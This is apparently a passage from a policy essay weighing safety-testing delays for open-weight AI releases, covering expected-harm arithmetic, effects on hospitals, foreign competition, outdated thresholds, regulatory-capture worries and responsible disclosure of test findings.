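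If there is a 10% chance that the model is this dangerous, and the second round of testing would certainly discover it, the delay prevents $1.8 million of expected harm (0.1 × $18 million) and costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile. If the tests would discover the danger only half the time, the delay prevents $0.9 million of expected harm and isn't worthwhile, unless hospitals also use those months to repair their systems.

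Weights can't be recalled once released, but this is a good reason to wait only if someone uses the delay to run a better test or fix software. Otherwise, waiting just moves the same decision and the same risk to a later date. A delay also does nothing if another company publishes an equally capable model the next day.

Even a temporary delay can do harm. A hospital that wanted to use the model to search its own software for flaws stays vulnerable for three more months. A series of short delays can also become a permanent ban that nobody decided on. Advice to wait should therefore include an end date and a test whose result could change the advice.

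### Objections

Foreign developers can ignore the advice, which is the most common practical objection to it. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. If only American developers wait, criminals can use a Chinese model and American companies lose customers. But an estimate of marginal risk already takes comparable Chinese models into account, so the testing institute should usually clear an American release that only matches them. Z.ai's caution with GLM-5.3 also suggests that some Chinese developers will delay a release for safety reasons. When they don't delay, the test findings can still help hospitals.

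Thresholds also go out of date. A score that is impressive in January may be ordinary by June, and attackers may have better scaffolds by then. A threshold based on what attackers can achieve, such as whether a gang without a hacker can take over a clinic's network, should last longer than one based on a test score. Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the affected tests whenever something important changes, such as the training data, the model's tools or how they release it. This works well while a model is still closed. If a threshold was too lenient for a model whose weights are already public, the institute can only update its warning.

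Critics also suspect that closed-model companies want these rules for commercial reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest firms. A three-month wait could ruin a start-up that has nothing else to sell, but would only inconvenience a company that earns money from a hosted service in the meantime.

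An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published similarly asks governments to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms", not on the assumption that closed models are safer. The signatories are right that closed models need testing too. But, as NTIA recognised, a government that waits for evidence may get it only after the release. A fairer way to address the worry about start-ups is to fund the tests publicly, limit how long they can take and exempt the large majority of models, which are far from dangerous.

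Finally, public findings may help attackers. If an institute announces that one open-weight model is the best at hacking, criminals learn which model to download. They could probably have learned this from the developer's advertised scores, so keeping the ranking secret would achieve little. Details of how the model broke into a particular kind of system are much more dangerous. Software makers usually get private notice of a flaw so they can repair it before anyone publishes it, and institutes can handle these details the same way.

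Özcan and colleagues suggest that institutes act as trusted intermediaries, turning sensitive results into guidance that doesn't expose the weaknesses. A hospital, for example, needs to know which software to update, how urgently, and whom to call if the update breaks a scanner, but not how the model got from the receptionist's computer to the patient records.
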